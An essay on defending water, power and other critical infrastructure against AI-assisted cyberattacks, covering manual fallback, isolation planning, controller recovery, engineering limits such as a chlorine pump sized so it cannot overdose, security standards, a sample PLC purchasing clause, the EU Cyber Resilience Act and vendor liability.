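On August 27, 2026, OpenAI published an open letter calling for a rapid effort to strengthen cyber defences. The signatories included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026) reports that banks, insurers and security vendors also signed.

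In OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, the signatories predict that AI-enabled attacks will become far more common within months. They want governments to give hospitals, water utilities and local governments access to defensive AI through trusted security providers, and to pay for defence where essential services lack staff or money. They ask AI companies for funding, training and hands-on support as well as access to models. Organisations that cannot patch a system without disrupting an essential service should use compensating controls and check that they work.

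These are mostly requests, and the letter contains no financial commitments. Specific offers to small operators are hard to find. Project Glasswing has some partners in power, water and health care, but it favours large organisations over rural hospitals and two-person waterworks. The letter's intended recipients do not include community banks, although larger financial companies signed it.

Small banks and hospitals may get most of their AI defences through large cloud providers. CSIS points out that small businesses that move their data to these providers can expect the same protection there as big corporations, although their own connection to the cloud remains a weak point. Moving to the cloud helps much less with equipment that has to stay on site, such as a pump controller or an old hospital scanner.

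IANS's *AI Defense Open Letter Highlights Critical Infrastructure Readiness Gap* (2026) collects objections from security specialists. Summer Craze Fowler argues that access won't help operators "if they don't have the staff that knows what to do with it". AI models can answer the same question differently each time, so someone has to build fixed limits around them, and Fowler asks who would do that at a local water company. Wolfgang Goerlich counted 116 signatories to the open letter, none of them a hospital or water utility. Josh More thinks that replacing old systems and restricting users' access would achieve more than another security product.

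*Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI 'Warning' Letter*, from the advocacy group Public Citizen, accuses the signatories of fighting to weaken or block safeguards on AI while warning about its dangers. That may be a reason to doubt their motives, but utilities need help regardless.

The staffing objection is strong against simply giving a utility a login to a powerful model, but weaker against the letter, because the signatories also call for hands-on help. None of them has committed to providing that help, however. An earlier workshop report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had already found that differences in resources strongly affected which infrastructure operators could adopt AI. It recommended that operators share staff and expertise.

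IANS suggests that a short-staffed operator could start by using AI to rank the flaws in its equipment. This is low-risk because the tool needs no connection to the plant and a person can check the ranking before acting on it. But it may save less work than it seems to, because CISA's patching decision tree already does much of the ranking, and the operator mainly lacks a list of its own devices and their connections.

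A two-person utility would probably need an outside company, or a service shared with its neighbours, for round-the-clock monitoring. The provider's analysts could run the AI triage and telephone the operator about the few alerts that matter. They would need to understand industrial equipment, since an analyst used to office networks might not know that a blocked command could flood a street. NIST warns that collecting monitoring data from many organisations makes a company an attractive target. If that company can also log in to its customers' plants, one break-in could give an attacker a way into all of them.

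## Keeping services running during an attack

When an intruder reaches the control system before anyone can respond, the operator has to keep the service running without trusted computers. Staff may be able to run equipment by hand, disconnect the plant from outside networks, or restore controllers from clean backups. Engineers can also choose pumps and valves so that even the worst command does little harm.

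### Running equipment by hand

At a small well, manual operation is simple. A technician turns a switch on the pump's electrical panel from automatic to hand, which takes the PLC out of the circuit, then watches the tank level and stops the pump when the tank is nearly full. This works only if the panel has such a switch and the tank has a gauge that doesn't depend on the PLC.

Larger systems run short of people. Suppose a regional utility has 200 pump stations, and one worker can look after four that are close together. It needs 50 workers on duty at all times, which takes 100 people working 12-hour shifts with no days off. With 60 field staff it can cover 120 stations for a few days, and fewer once people need rest, so it has to decide in advance which stations matter most. It needs far fewer people if the PLCs at the stations still work, because each can keep controlling its own pump without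 the control room.

The best-known test of falling back to manual control came in Ukraine on December 23, 2015. Intruders took over control-room computers at three electricity distribution companies and opened circuit breakers, cutting off about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours. But the attackers had also ruined the devices that linked the substations to the control rooms, so the companies had to work without normal remote control for months, which tied up crews. The substations still had manual controls and staff were used to them, which probably helped the crews restore power quickly.

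Manual work is a poorer substitute where computers handle a large volume of transactions. In 2025 an attack crippled airport software from Collins Aerospace, and flights were cancelled and delayed for weeks, according to Waterfall Security's *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (2026). Airport staff could check in some passengers by hand, but much more slowly. The airports could not repair the software themselves because a supplier ran it. Waterfall, which sells one-way gateways, concludes that critical systems run by third parties need rapid recovery or a manual fallback.

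### How many plants could do it

The main figures on readiness come from *SANS 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey Insights* (SANS Institute, 2026). The SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training company, asked 696 people who work in industrial security whether their critical processes could keep producing safely in manual mode, without central control, for more than 48 hours. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 15 percent called their organisation fully capable, 34 percent called it partially capable and 40 percent did not know. The remaining 11 percent presumably said it was not capable.

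The 15 percent figure therefore doesn't mean that the other 85 percent of plants would stop. Some respondents may be office security staff who don't know what the plant's engineers can do. Hinton (2026) points out in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* that seven vendors sponsored the survey, several of which sell monitoring tools. Still, it is worrying that 40 percent of the people responsible for security answered "don't know". Christopher cautions against treating an untested assumption as a capability.

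Forty-eight hours is also short compared with many outages. Among the ransomware incidents that respondents reported, 31 percent stopped a facility or system for 8 to 30 days, and another 11 percent did so for one to three months. If an organisation that can operate by hand for only two days had lost central control for the whole outage, it could not have kept running through at least four in ten of these incidents.

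Senior executives, whom SANS surveyed as a separate and smaller group, were much more confident. All of them expected production to continue if attackers fully compromised their office IT, with 62 percent expecting to rely temporarily on manual controls. The two groups answered different questions, so the gap is only suggestive. But the executives also said that only 58 percent of their programmes require plant managers and frontline operators to attend incident drills, compared with 83 percent for office IT security staff. Many drills may therefore leave out the people who would have to run the plant manually.

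In an earlier survey, 56 percent of organisations had a documented and exercised plan in 2023 for running their engineering systems in a reduced or manual mode, according to the SANS Institute. This seems more encouraging, but having such a plan is different from being able to follow it for more than two days, so the two results do not show that readiness has fallen.

### Planning to disconnect

In May 2026, CISA launched CI Fortify, a programme to prepare operators for a crisis or conflict. Its premise is that hostile states are already inside some critical systems and telephone networks, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Launches ‘CI Fortify’ to Prepare Critical Infrastructure for Geopolitical Cyber Conflict*. CISA asks operators to develop the ability to isolate and recover their systems. TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation* describes isolation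 as disconnecting from outside parties and continuing to work without reliable internet, phone service, vendors or suppliers, and recovery as restoring compromised systems while still cut off. Isolation is expected to last weeks or months, with service at a reduced level, according to Particle.news' *CISA Launches ‘CI Fortify’ to Help Critical Infrastructure Run for Weeks*.

Isolation temporarily removes every connection, so it takes much more preparation than everyday segmentation. Australia led the work on detailed instructions for isolation, with CISA and other partners. WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* (2026) dates the instructions to July 27, the second day of the attacks on Minnesota's water systems.

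The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026) tells operators to begin with the smallest set of systems that can deliver the service. Operators then identify the customers who cannot do without it, such as hospitals or military bases, and set a target in megawatts or gallons a day. Next they group systems by importance, map every connection to the vital ones and build points where they can cut those connections. They then write an isolation plan and test it. The guidance illustrates the plan with an imaginary electricity transmission company that disconnects in five stages. The right-hand column below lists the likely effects.

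| Stage | What the company cuts | What staff probably lose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Access for people working remotely | Repairs and adjustments from home |
| 2 | Remote access from elsewhere on the company's premises | Work on the control system from an office desk |
| 3 | All links between OT and other systems | Automatic production reports and any shared office services |
| 4 | Less important links to other companies' control systems | Some live data from neighbouring grids |
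| 5 | Every remaining link | Automatic coordination with the wider grid |

The company should decide beforehand what triggers each stage. Otherwise managers have to weigh a definite loss of convenience against an uncertain threat during an attack, and they may wait too long. The company should also keep a paper copy of the plan, since a copy on the office network may be unavailable when staff need it.

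Plants often depend on the office network in undocumented ways. The control system may use the office's login service, get the time from an internet server or keep its backups on shared storage. Disconnecting the plant from the office network can then be enough to stop operations. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends periodically testing the isolation of all vital systems together, because testing one system alone can miss what the others need. It also warns that operators will compete for the same vendors, fuel and treatment chemicals in a crisis.

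Few plants seem close to ready. Only 13 percent of OT network segments are fully isolated, according to Forescout data reported by Kovacs (2026) in *Only 13% of OT Network Segments Are Fully Isolated*. A utility with wells scattered across a county may never manage full isolation, because it relies on a phone company's network to reach them. Under the Australian guidance, it can use strong encryption on dedicated devices instead, but should treat the phone company's network as hostile. The utility also needs a plan for losing that network, and the simplest is probably to let each well's PLC run on its own while staff visit the wells in turn.

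Disconnecting stops an intruder from sending new commands, but a malicious change already stored in a controller can still take effect. It also cuts off outside monitoring of the plant, unless the operator keeps a one-way link for sending data out. Disconnecting is therefore most useful early in an attack, or to keep the situation stable while staff rebuild.

CI Fortify is voluntary. Cybersecurity Dive reports that CISA has begun pilot assessments of operators' ability to work in isolation and wants equipment vendors to remove obstacles to isolation and recovery. Particle.news adds that the assessments will expand as CISA hires more staff, which may take time after its recent cuts. James Winebrenner, head of the network security vendor Elisity, said in a CSO Online article reposted by longform.social that the programme "gets the doctrine right" but lacks investment by operators.

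### Rebuilding a controller

If an attacker changes the password on a well's PLC and alters its program, the technician needs a replacement controller or a way to reset the existing one, a trusted copy of the program, the programming software, and a record of the network settings and set points. Without all of these, someone may have to reconstruct the program from memory and old drawings.

The copy has to be offline, because an intruder who can reach the backups can delete or alter them. It also has to predate the intrusion. The intruders at Littleton stayed for about ten months. If intruders stayed that long at a utility that kept only six months of backups, and changed a control program in the first week, the utility would have no clean version left. Keeping a dated copy from every authorised change prevents this and costs little, since control programs are small and may change only twice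 a year.

A backup that nobody has loaded may be incomplete. Staff can test it by loading it onto a spare PLC and checking that the PLC responds correctly to a simulated tank level. According to Crowell's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*, CISA also asks operators to look for recovery steps that rely on a licensing server or the business network. An engineer with the right backup might still be unable to open it because the programming software has to check its licence over the internet.

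Spare parts help more with single failures than with widespread attacks. One spare controller will restore one pump, but if an attacker disables 20 identical controllers, the other 19 will have no replacement. Neighbouring utilities could share a stock of spares, though they may all need it on the same day if the same contractor set up their networks. A spare also has the same flaws as the controller it replaces, so staff have to close the intruder's route before connecting it.

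Organisations that practise recovery regularly tend to expect to recover faster. In the 2026 SANS survey, 27 percent of all respondents thought they could restore their most critical facility within a day, compared with 46 percent of those who tested their plans at least yearly and fully included control systems in their continuity planning. These are estimates, and well-run organisations may both test more and recover faster for other reasons. Hinton cites a finding by the data-protection company Cohesity that real recoveries take about twice as long as planned. In SANS's previous survey, almost one in five incidents took more than a month to fix completely (SANS Institute, 2025).

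### Starting from the worst outcome

Idaho National Laboratory, part of the US Department of Energy, developed a method called consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering. It assumes that a capable attacker will get in, so it sets likelihood aside at the start, whereas a conventional risk assessment multiplies an event's severity by its likelihood. This is appealing when AI is changing the likelihood of attacks faster than anyone can measure it.

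The method has four steps. The operator first picks the few outcomes it could not tolerate, then maps the equipment, people and suppliers involved in each. Next it works out how an attacker could cause each outcome and what the attacker would need to know. Finally, engineers change the plant so that the attack cannot cause that outcome, or at least so staff can detect the attack and recover.

A hypothetical plant treats 150,000 litres of water an hour and adds chlorine from a solution containing 120 grams per litre. The intolerable outcome is a dangerous dose of chlorine. The dose is *r* × *c* ÷ *Q*, where *r* is the pump's delivery rate, *c* is the strength of the solution and *Q* is the flow of water. For a normal dose of 2 milligrams per litre, the pump has to deliver 2.5 litres of solution an hour.

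The plant's pump can deliver 25 litres an hour because that was the size the contractor had in stock, so anyone who controls the PLC can raise the chlorine dose to 20 milligrams per litre. A smaller pump that physically cannot deliver more than 5 litres an hour would limit the chlorine dose to 4 milligrams per litre, which is the US limit for the yearly average in drinking water. A maximum set in the pump's software would be weaker protection because an intruder might be able to change it.

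The smaller pump is not enough by itself, because the dose also depends on the flow. If the flow halves while the pump runs at full speed, the dose doubles to 8. The engineers wire the pump's power through a mechanical switch that opens when the flow drops too low, so that no message from the PLC can keep the pump running. They also feed the pump from a small 60-litre tank, which holds a normal day's supply and which a worker refills by hand. An attacker running the pump at full speed would empty the tank in 12 hours and could then add no more.

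These limits would also contain accidental errors. CyberScoop gives the example of an AI model that misreads odd sensor values at a water plant and recommends a change that alters the chemical dose. The pump cannot exceed its maximum, regardless of where the command came from.

Even with a smaller pump, an attacker could still turn the chlorine off. To detect this, the plant needs a separate chlorine meter that sounds an alarm without going through the PLC, and staff who test the water by hand. A smaller pump also limits the dose, and the operator may sometimes want a higher one to deal with contamination. A larger pump locked in a cupboard would cover that need, provided someone can come and fit it.

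Chemical works and refineries get similar protection from safety instrumented systems, but those contain computers too. In 2017 attackers reached the safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant, where staff had left the key switch in the position that allows reprogramming. The attackers' code accidentally triggered a shutdown, which led to their discovery. A relief valve that opens at a set pressure has no program to alter, so it makes a good last resort if a digital safety system fails.

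The method's main weakness is that it protects only against outcomes somebody thought of. It also takes time from engineers who know the process well, and a two-person utility has no such engineers. A state agency or trade association could probably study one typical small plant and publish the changes, since many small plants use similar pumps and tanks. No public studies appear to compare attacked plants with and without these changes, but the argument for a pump that cannot overdose rests on simple physics.

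### The OT Cyber Coalition's case

On November 17, 2026, the OT Cyber Coalition, the industry group that had asked CISA for a directive on federal control systems, published a broader report. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* argues that attackers using AI now move faster than traditional defences, so US policy on AI security must make keeping services running a central aim. The coalition drew on four roundtables with nearly 70 people from infrastructure sectors, government and the security community.

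A coalition's report makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration on basic security, AI-based defences for operational technology (OT), and resilience during disruption. They include stronger secure-by-design requirements for vendors, protection for old equipment that nobody can patch, and better funding for operators with few resources, according to *New report urges stronger OT security* (The IT Nerd, 2026). The coalition also wants AI developers, agencies and operators to work together more closely.

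The coalition represents companies that sell OT security products. Claroty, one of its founding members, also sponsored the SANS survey, whose 15 percent figure the report cites. Members stand to gain from spending on AI-based defences, but not from spending on a hand switch or a smaller dosing pump. The coalition can also overstate the threat. In October it referred to attacks on "hundreds of water systems", as Greig reported, although CISA had counted only "over 100" exposed systems.

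The report's central claim is still reasonable, because operators can prepare manual controls without waiting for better AI or for patches that may never come. But resilience is missing only from AI policy. Federal infrastructure policy has included it since at least 2013, and CI Fortify had launched six months before the report appeared. The larger gap seems to be between the guidance and what operators have done.

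John Strand, who owns Black Hills Information Security, told The IT Nerd that the recommendations were good but 15 or 20 years late. He also said that operators cannot isolate some old systems without causing serious operational problems. This is a strong objection to a single deadline for all plants, but a weaker reason not to plan, because an operator that finds such a system before an attack can at least work around it.

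Other proposals prioritise national coordination. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* predicts that an attack on several sectors would disrupt digital communications, so it proposes a physical operations centre where agencies could work face to face. It also notes that CISA lacks clear authority to direct other agencies in a crisis. An operations centre cannot restart equipment itself, but coordination matters because utilities acting alone could make things worse for each other. For example, if a gas company disconnects without warning, a power station may not know how much fuel to expect.

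### The price of rarely used skills

For a utility with two workers, a half-day drill every quarter takes 32 working hours a year, which costs $1,600 at $50 an hour. If practice would shorten a serious outage by a day, and a day without water costs the town $50,000, the drills pay for themselves when such an outage happens more than about once in 31 years. These figures are invented, but storms, power cuts and worn-out controllers can cause outages too, not only cyberattacks, so that rate does not seem hard to reach.

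Practicing manual operation takes staff time away from other work. A utility with a controller on the open internet should disconnect it before spending that time on drills. Running equipment by hand also carries risks, such as a tired worker overfilling a tank. A real drill should therefore take place when demand is low and someone is ready to switch back to automatic control.

The SANS Institute, which sells training, recommends quarterly tabletop exercises, led by engineers, in which staff talk through an incident. These cost little and can reveal that nobody knows whom to phone, but they don't test equipment, so they won't reveal that a valve has rusted shut. Spending one day a year running the most important pump by hand would be a useful addition.

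Large utilities face a harder choice, because keeping enough staff for full manual operation would mean paying many of them to wait for an emergency. It is probably cheaper to train office staff and recent retirees for simple tasks, agree to share workers with neighbouring utilities, and accept that only the most important sites can be run manually. Local automatic controls can keep some of the others running.

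An organization can also lose skills when one person leaves. In the SANS survey, 68 percent of respondents said that losing one or two key people would delay their response or put it at severe risk. A drill led by the most experienced operator will not reveal this problem, so some drills should exclude that person.

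## Software-security standards and purchasing rules

Operators can secure the controllers they already own, but only the vendor can change how new ones ship. In 2023 the CyberAv3ngers group broke into controllers made by Unitronics, many of which still had their factory password. Unitronics soon released software that makes customers set a new one. Owners of existing controllers had to install it themselves, but later buyers got the protection automatically.

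It can also be cheaper for the vendor to fix a security weakness before sale than for owners to fix it afterward. Suppose a vendor can give a new PLC a safer login for $500,000 in engineering time and expects to sell 10,000 of them. That adds $50 to the cost of each. If owners instead had to pay a technician $150 to secure each controller after delivery, securing all of them would cost $1.5 million, and some owners would never do it.

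A vendor may decide against adding a safer login to its equipment. A town manager comparing two programmable logic controllers (PLCs) can see the price and the warranty, but not how well each one checks who is sending it commands. If both vendors claim to be secure, the town will probably buy the cheaper model. If an attacker later stops a pump that the PLC controls, the town bears most of the cost, because software licences usually limit what the vendor owes. Changing vendors is expensive too, since a plant's control programs rarely run on another company's equipment.

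Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, wrote in 2025 that "we know how to build secure products and services" but the commercial incentives to do so are too weak, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*. Governments can try to strengthen those incentives through voluntary standards, their own purchases, conditions on sale, or the courts.

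### What the standards ask of vendors

Secure by design is the principle that vendors should ship products safe by default and not leave security to the customer. CISA began promoting it in April 2023 and invited companies to sign a pledge a year later. The Record's *These major software firms took CISA's secure-by-design pledge* lists the pledge's seven goals, including eliminating default passwords and whole categories of flaws, and getting more customers to install patches. The pledge is voluntary and covers business software and cloud services, not physical products, so a company could sign it and still sell PLCs with default passwords.

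NIST's Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) divides secure development practices into four groups. A vendor of programmable logic controllers, for example, would assign and train people to handle security, protect its source code and releases from tampering, design and test the firmware to avoid flaws, and fix flaws reported after the sale. The framework leaves the methods to the vendor and has no pass mark. Companies of any size can therefore use it, but a buyer learns little from a vendor's statement that it does.

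A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components inside a product, with details such as supplier and version. When the wolfSSL maintainers fixed the certificate flaw in April 2026, a utility with an SBOM for its cellular gateway could have checked it for a wolfSSL version older than 5.9.1 without waiting for the gateway's vendor. Smith (2026), in *CISA Updates SBOM Minimum Elements, Replacing 2021 NTIA Guidance*, reports that CISA revised the US baseline for these lists in July. An SBOM doesn't show whether the product uses the flawed part of a component, so it can cause false alarms. Someone also has to keep checking it against newly published flaws, which a two-person utility would probably leave to a contractor.

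Other flaws come from the programming language. C and C++ let a program read or write outside the memory set aside for its data, which an attacker may be able to exploit to run their own code. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors. Microsoft has traced about 70 percent of its vulnerabilities to memory errors, and Google has found a similar share among the serious flaws in Chrome. CISA asked vendors to publish plans by the start of 2026 for dealing with these errors.

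Rewriting the firmware of a PLC that has run pumps reliably for ten years would be costly and could introduce new faults. Vendors would do better to start with new products and with the code that handles network messages.

The main security standards for industrial equipment are the IEC 62443 series, from the International Society of Automation and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Part 4-1 covers how a vendor develops and maintains a product, much as the SSDF does. Part 4-2 lists the security functions that a component such as a PLC should have, including ways to identify users and check firmware. Independent laboratories can certify products against both parts.

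Part 4-2 also grades those functions by the kind of attacker they should withstand. Level 1 covers accidental misuse. Level 2 assumes a deliberate attacker with simple methods and general skills, while level 3 assumes sophisticated methods and knowledge of industrial systems. Level 4 adds extensive resources. AI makes levels 2 and 3 harder to tell apart because it can supply some of the industrial knowledge an attacker needs, as it did in the campaign against Siemens controllers. A utility that chose level 2 because few of its likely attackers understood PLCs should probably reconsider.

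### The US attestation rule and its repeal

The US government buys so much software that its contract conditions can change products sold to other customers too. It tried to use this influence after the 2020 SolarWinds attack, in which intruders hid malicious code in an update to widely used network-management software. *Software De-Simplified*, an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, traces the government's software purchasing rule to that attack. In May 2021 President Biden ordered agencies to tighten their software purchasing, and NIST then updated its Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) to define good practice.

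In a September 2022 memo, the White House budget office (OMB) told agencies to obtain a signed statement, called a self-attestation, before using certain outside software. That memo was M-22-18, and a companion, M-23-16, followed in 2023 (*OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach*, 2026). CISA published a common form for the statement in March 2024. An executive at the software company had to declare that the company built its software in a secure environment, tried to use trustworthy components and kept records of their origin, and checked for vulnerabilities with automated tools. The company did not have to submit test results, but a false statement could have legal consequences.

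OMB dropped the requirement on January 23, 2026. Vought (2026), in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, called it "unproven and burdensome" and objected that it neglected insecure hardware. Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware and write assurance policies that fit their risks. They may keep using the form or add a contract term entitling them to a current SBOM on request. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) describes the earlier tools as optional resources.

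Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) interprets the change as a move away from a "one-size fits-all" approach. A good argument for this move is that a payroll program and a dam's control system need different checks. But the common form let a vendor answer every agency at once. Now each agency can ask different questions, and an agency with few security specialists may not ask any.

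Some federal conditions remain. FedRAMP's patching deadlines bind cloud providers, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy notes that CISA has ordered agencies to replace network-boundary devices that vendors no longer support. That order gives agencies a reason to ask about support periods before buying. According to the center, the June 2026 executive order on AI relies on voluntary cooperation and directives to agencies, not on a new regulatory regime.

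The purchasing rules are still changing. *Federal acquisition overhaul moves from plan to proposed rules* (Wakeman, 2026) reports that a general rewrite of the federal purchasing rulebook will affect security requirements. The Pentagon has also halted the next phase of its compliance programme for defence contractors, and Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps* suggests that this was partly because companies had trouble meeting the existing standards. The programme covers contractors' own networks, so the halt has little direct effect on PLC security.

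### Evidence that products changed

Vought was right that the attestation rule was unproven, but his memo cites no evidence that it failed. No public study appears to compare products from before and after the vendors signed, and agencies had collected the common form for less than two years. The rule may have helped in companies where an executive refused to sign until the engineers had fixed something, but a careless company could have signed without checking.

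Software bills of materials (SBOMs) should help infrastructure operators find affected products faster after someone reports a flaw in a shared component, but nobody seems to have measured whether they do.

According to CISA, 68 companies signed its secure-by-design pledge at the start, and more than 250 had joined by a later update. Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026), a security company's blog post, gives a total of 367 in June 2026. After six months, signatories told The Record that they had made significant improvements. These are the companies' own accounts, and companies that volunteer for such a pledge probably care more about security than most. CISA tracked progress internally, but its official Jack Cable told The Record that it would not remove signatories that fell behind. Buyers therefore can't treat a signature as proof that a company's products are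 safe.

The evidence for memory-safe languages is much better. Google began writing new parts of its Android phone software in these languages, and the share of Android vulnerabilities that came from memory errors fell from 76 percent in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024. The number of these vulnerabilities also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022. Google did its own counting, and it made the change for engineering reasons, not because of a purchasing rule. Still, the results suggest that buyers should ask for changes they can observe in the product and rely less on descriptions of the vendor's process.

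### A contract clause for a PLC

A security requirement in a purchasing contract has little force without a test or a remedy. The utility first puts the requirement in its request for bids, so that vendors include its cost in their bids. It then tests the equipment before paying. If the vendor later breaks a promise, the utility can use the remedy in the contract.

The sample below is for a PLC that a utility plans to use for 12 years. A lawyer would need to adapt it to local law.

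| Subject | Sample wording | How the utility checks |
|---|---|---|
| Default passwords | The vendor shall not ship controllers with a shared factory password. Each controller shall refuse remote changes until the utility sets its own password. | Try to change the program of a new controller on a test bench before paying |
| Support period | The vendor shall supply free security patches for 12 years after delivery. | Record the end date with the purchase |
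| Patch deadline | If a flaw lets an attacker control or stop the controller, the vendor shall supply a workaround within 7 days of the first report and a tested patch within 30 days. | Compare the vendor's notices with the public CVE entry |
| Flaw reporting | The vendor shall warn the utility within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw in this model. It shall supply a current SBOM on request. | Request the SBOM at delivery and confirm the contact address every year |
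| Remedy | If the vendor misses a patch deadline by 60 days, it shall take the controller back and refund one-twelfth of the price for each remaining year of support. | Keep the invoice and the vendor's notices |

The patch clause defines a serious flaw by what an attacker can do with it, so the vendor can't avoid the deadline by giving the flaw a low severity score. The 30-day deadline matches Anthropic's planned disclosure deadline for serious flaws. A safety controller would need a longer deadline to allow for recertification.

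A shorter deadline could do harm if the vendor skipped testing to meet it. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) lists outages at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase and others within about a week in November, and cites reporting that links them to hurried patches. The clause therefore calls for a quick workaround first and a tested patch later, though it can't force the utility to install the patch.

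For a $3,600 controller that fails the test after four years, the refund would be $2,400. The utility would still have to pay someone to install a replacement. The remedy puts much more pressure on the vendor if many customers have the same clause, since refunds on 1,000 such controllers would cost $2.4 million.

A small utility negotiating alone will rarely get these terms. If it buys three controllers for $10,800, the vendor can decline the contract. Many small utilities also buy through a contractor, who would have to obtain the same promises from the vendor and pass them on.

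Model clauses solve part of the problem because a utility can copy them without hiring a specialist. A US energy industry group published model purchasing language for control systems in 2014, and in January 2025 CISA and its partners listed 12 security features for buyers of operational technology. Utilities can also gain bargaining power by buying jointly. If 200 utilities each wanted three of these controllers, a state agency or trade association could negotiate one contract worth about $2.2 million.

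All 200 might end up with the same model, and one new flaw would then expose them all. The group could reduce this risk by approving two or three vendors on the same terms.

### Security as a condition of sale in the European Union

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) makes basic security a condition of selling a product in the EU, so buyers there will not have to negotiate for it. The European Parliament passed the law by 517 votes to 12. It covers hardware and software whose expected use involves a direct or indirect data connection, according to Parliament's summary of the vote, also titled *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024). Covered products range from programmable logic controllers (PLCs) to baby monitors, but medical devices and cars fall under separate rules.

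From December 11, 2027, a vendor may sell a product only if it has no known exploitable vulnerabilities and comes with secure default settings, protection against unauthorised access and a way to receive security updates, which must normally be free. The vendor must also test the product regularly and tell buyers the month and year in which support will end.

Vendors must support a product for as long as customers can be expected to use it, and generally for at least five years. Five years would be too short for most PLCs, and a vendor that chose it would have to document its reasons. But vendors may take competitors' support periods into account, so an entire industry could settle on a short one. If that happens, the European Commission can set a longer minimum for the product category.

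Vendors must draw up an SBOM, but it only has to cover the top-level components, and they don't have to give it to customers. If wolfSSL were inside another component of a gateway, the SBOM might omit it. A European utility that wants a full SBOM still needs a contract clause like the one above.

The reporting duties under the EU Cyber Resilience Act began on September 11, 2026, more than a year before the product rules (NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). Until then, companies had mostly shared information about vulnerabilities voluntarily (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, *Get Ready*, 2026).

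| Report | Flaw that attackers are using | Severe incident affecting a product's security |
|---|---|---|
| Within 24 hours of learning of it | Early warning | Early warning, including any suspicion of a malicious act |
| Within 72 hours | General details of the product and flaw, and steps users can take | Initial assessment, and steps users can take |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or workaround is available | One month after the 72-hour report |

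Vendors file these reports on a single platform, which sends them to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026) reported that the platform was live by September 14. Vendors must also inform affected users. According to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026), organisations that support open-source projects must report too, to the extent that they help develop the product. The platform will hold sensitive information about flaws that may have no patch yet, so the law lets a national team delay forwarding a report in exceptional circumstances.

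The law's reporting duties apply to covered products of any age, but its other requirements apply to a product sold before December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies it after that date. If a vendor learns that attackers are exploiting a PLC from 2015, it must report the flaw and warn the owners, who would then know to block access to the controller, but this law does not require the vendor to write a patch.

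Fines for breaking the main rules can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Authorities can also order a product off the market and buy products under a cover identity to test them. The law exempts small companies from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline, and open-source stewards from all fines.

The law requires stricter assessment of firewalls, routers and VPN products before sale. The Commission's 2022 proposal also listed PLCs, but the final law does not. Mondaq's *The Cyber Resilience Act Is Rewriting the Rules of Digital Products Safety* explains that vendors of standard products can declare compliance themselves. For most PLCs, the European system will therefore start with a self-declaration, as the American one did. But vendors under the European system must meet specific requirements for the product and keep test reports, and they face inspections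 and fines.

Utilities outside the EU may also benefit, because a vendor that sells worldwide has little reason to build a less secure version for them. But they may not get the same support period or warnings unless their contracts require it.

### Whether vendors should pay for breaches

A fine goes to the state and doesn't compensate the utility for its broken pump. Liability would let victims recover some of their losses from the vendor. It would also address the market's weakness more directly, because a vendor that expected to pay for breaches would have a financial reason to spend the extra $50 on a safer login.

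Political interest in vendor liability has grown in Britain, where the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost the economy an estimated £1.9 billion. That November, a House of Commons committee listed the lack of vendor liability among the most pressing risks to economic and national security. Martin reports that the government promised in its October 2026 budget to consult in 2027 on "where liability for cyber breaches should sit". British and Australian laws set basic security requirements for consumer smart devices but do not cover industrial controllers.

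The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and Oracle, has argued that liability would stifle innovation. Small vendors, which water utilities often depend on, might also leave the market if they couldn't get insurance.

Deciding what counts as fault is a harder problem. The US government backed vendor liability in its 2023 cybersecurity strategy, reviving a debate that *Design questions in the software liability debate* (Messieh, 2024) traces back decades. The strategy also proposed protecting companies that followed good practice from liability, with the SSDF as one possible basis. According to Martin, the effort stalled over how to define the standard of care. All large programs have flaws, so a vendor can't reasonably owe damages for every one. In the July 2026 water attacks, a court would also have had to divide the blame among the vendor, the contractor who installed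 an open modem and the utility that left a password unchanged.

AI could make the standard of care stricter. If a model can search a controller's firmware for flaws at a cost of a few thousand dollars, a vendor that never runs such a search will find it harder to argue that a serious flaw was unavoidable. A stricter standard would hurt small vendors that can afford the search but not the repairs.

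The EU is extending strict liability to software, so victims will not have to prove negligence. The rules cover defects caused by missing security updates, and member states must adopt them by December 2026. The rules mainly protect individuals, so a resident made ill by contaminated water might have a claim, but a utility could not use them to recover the cost of a damaged pump.

Holding vendors liable for a short list of avoidable failures seems more workable than holding them liable for software flaws in general. A vendor could owe damages for shipping products with a shared factory password, ignoring a credible report of a serious flaw, or ending patches before the promised date. Courts could decide such cases without judging the quality of the software as a whole.

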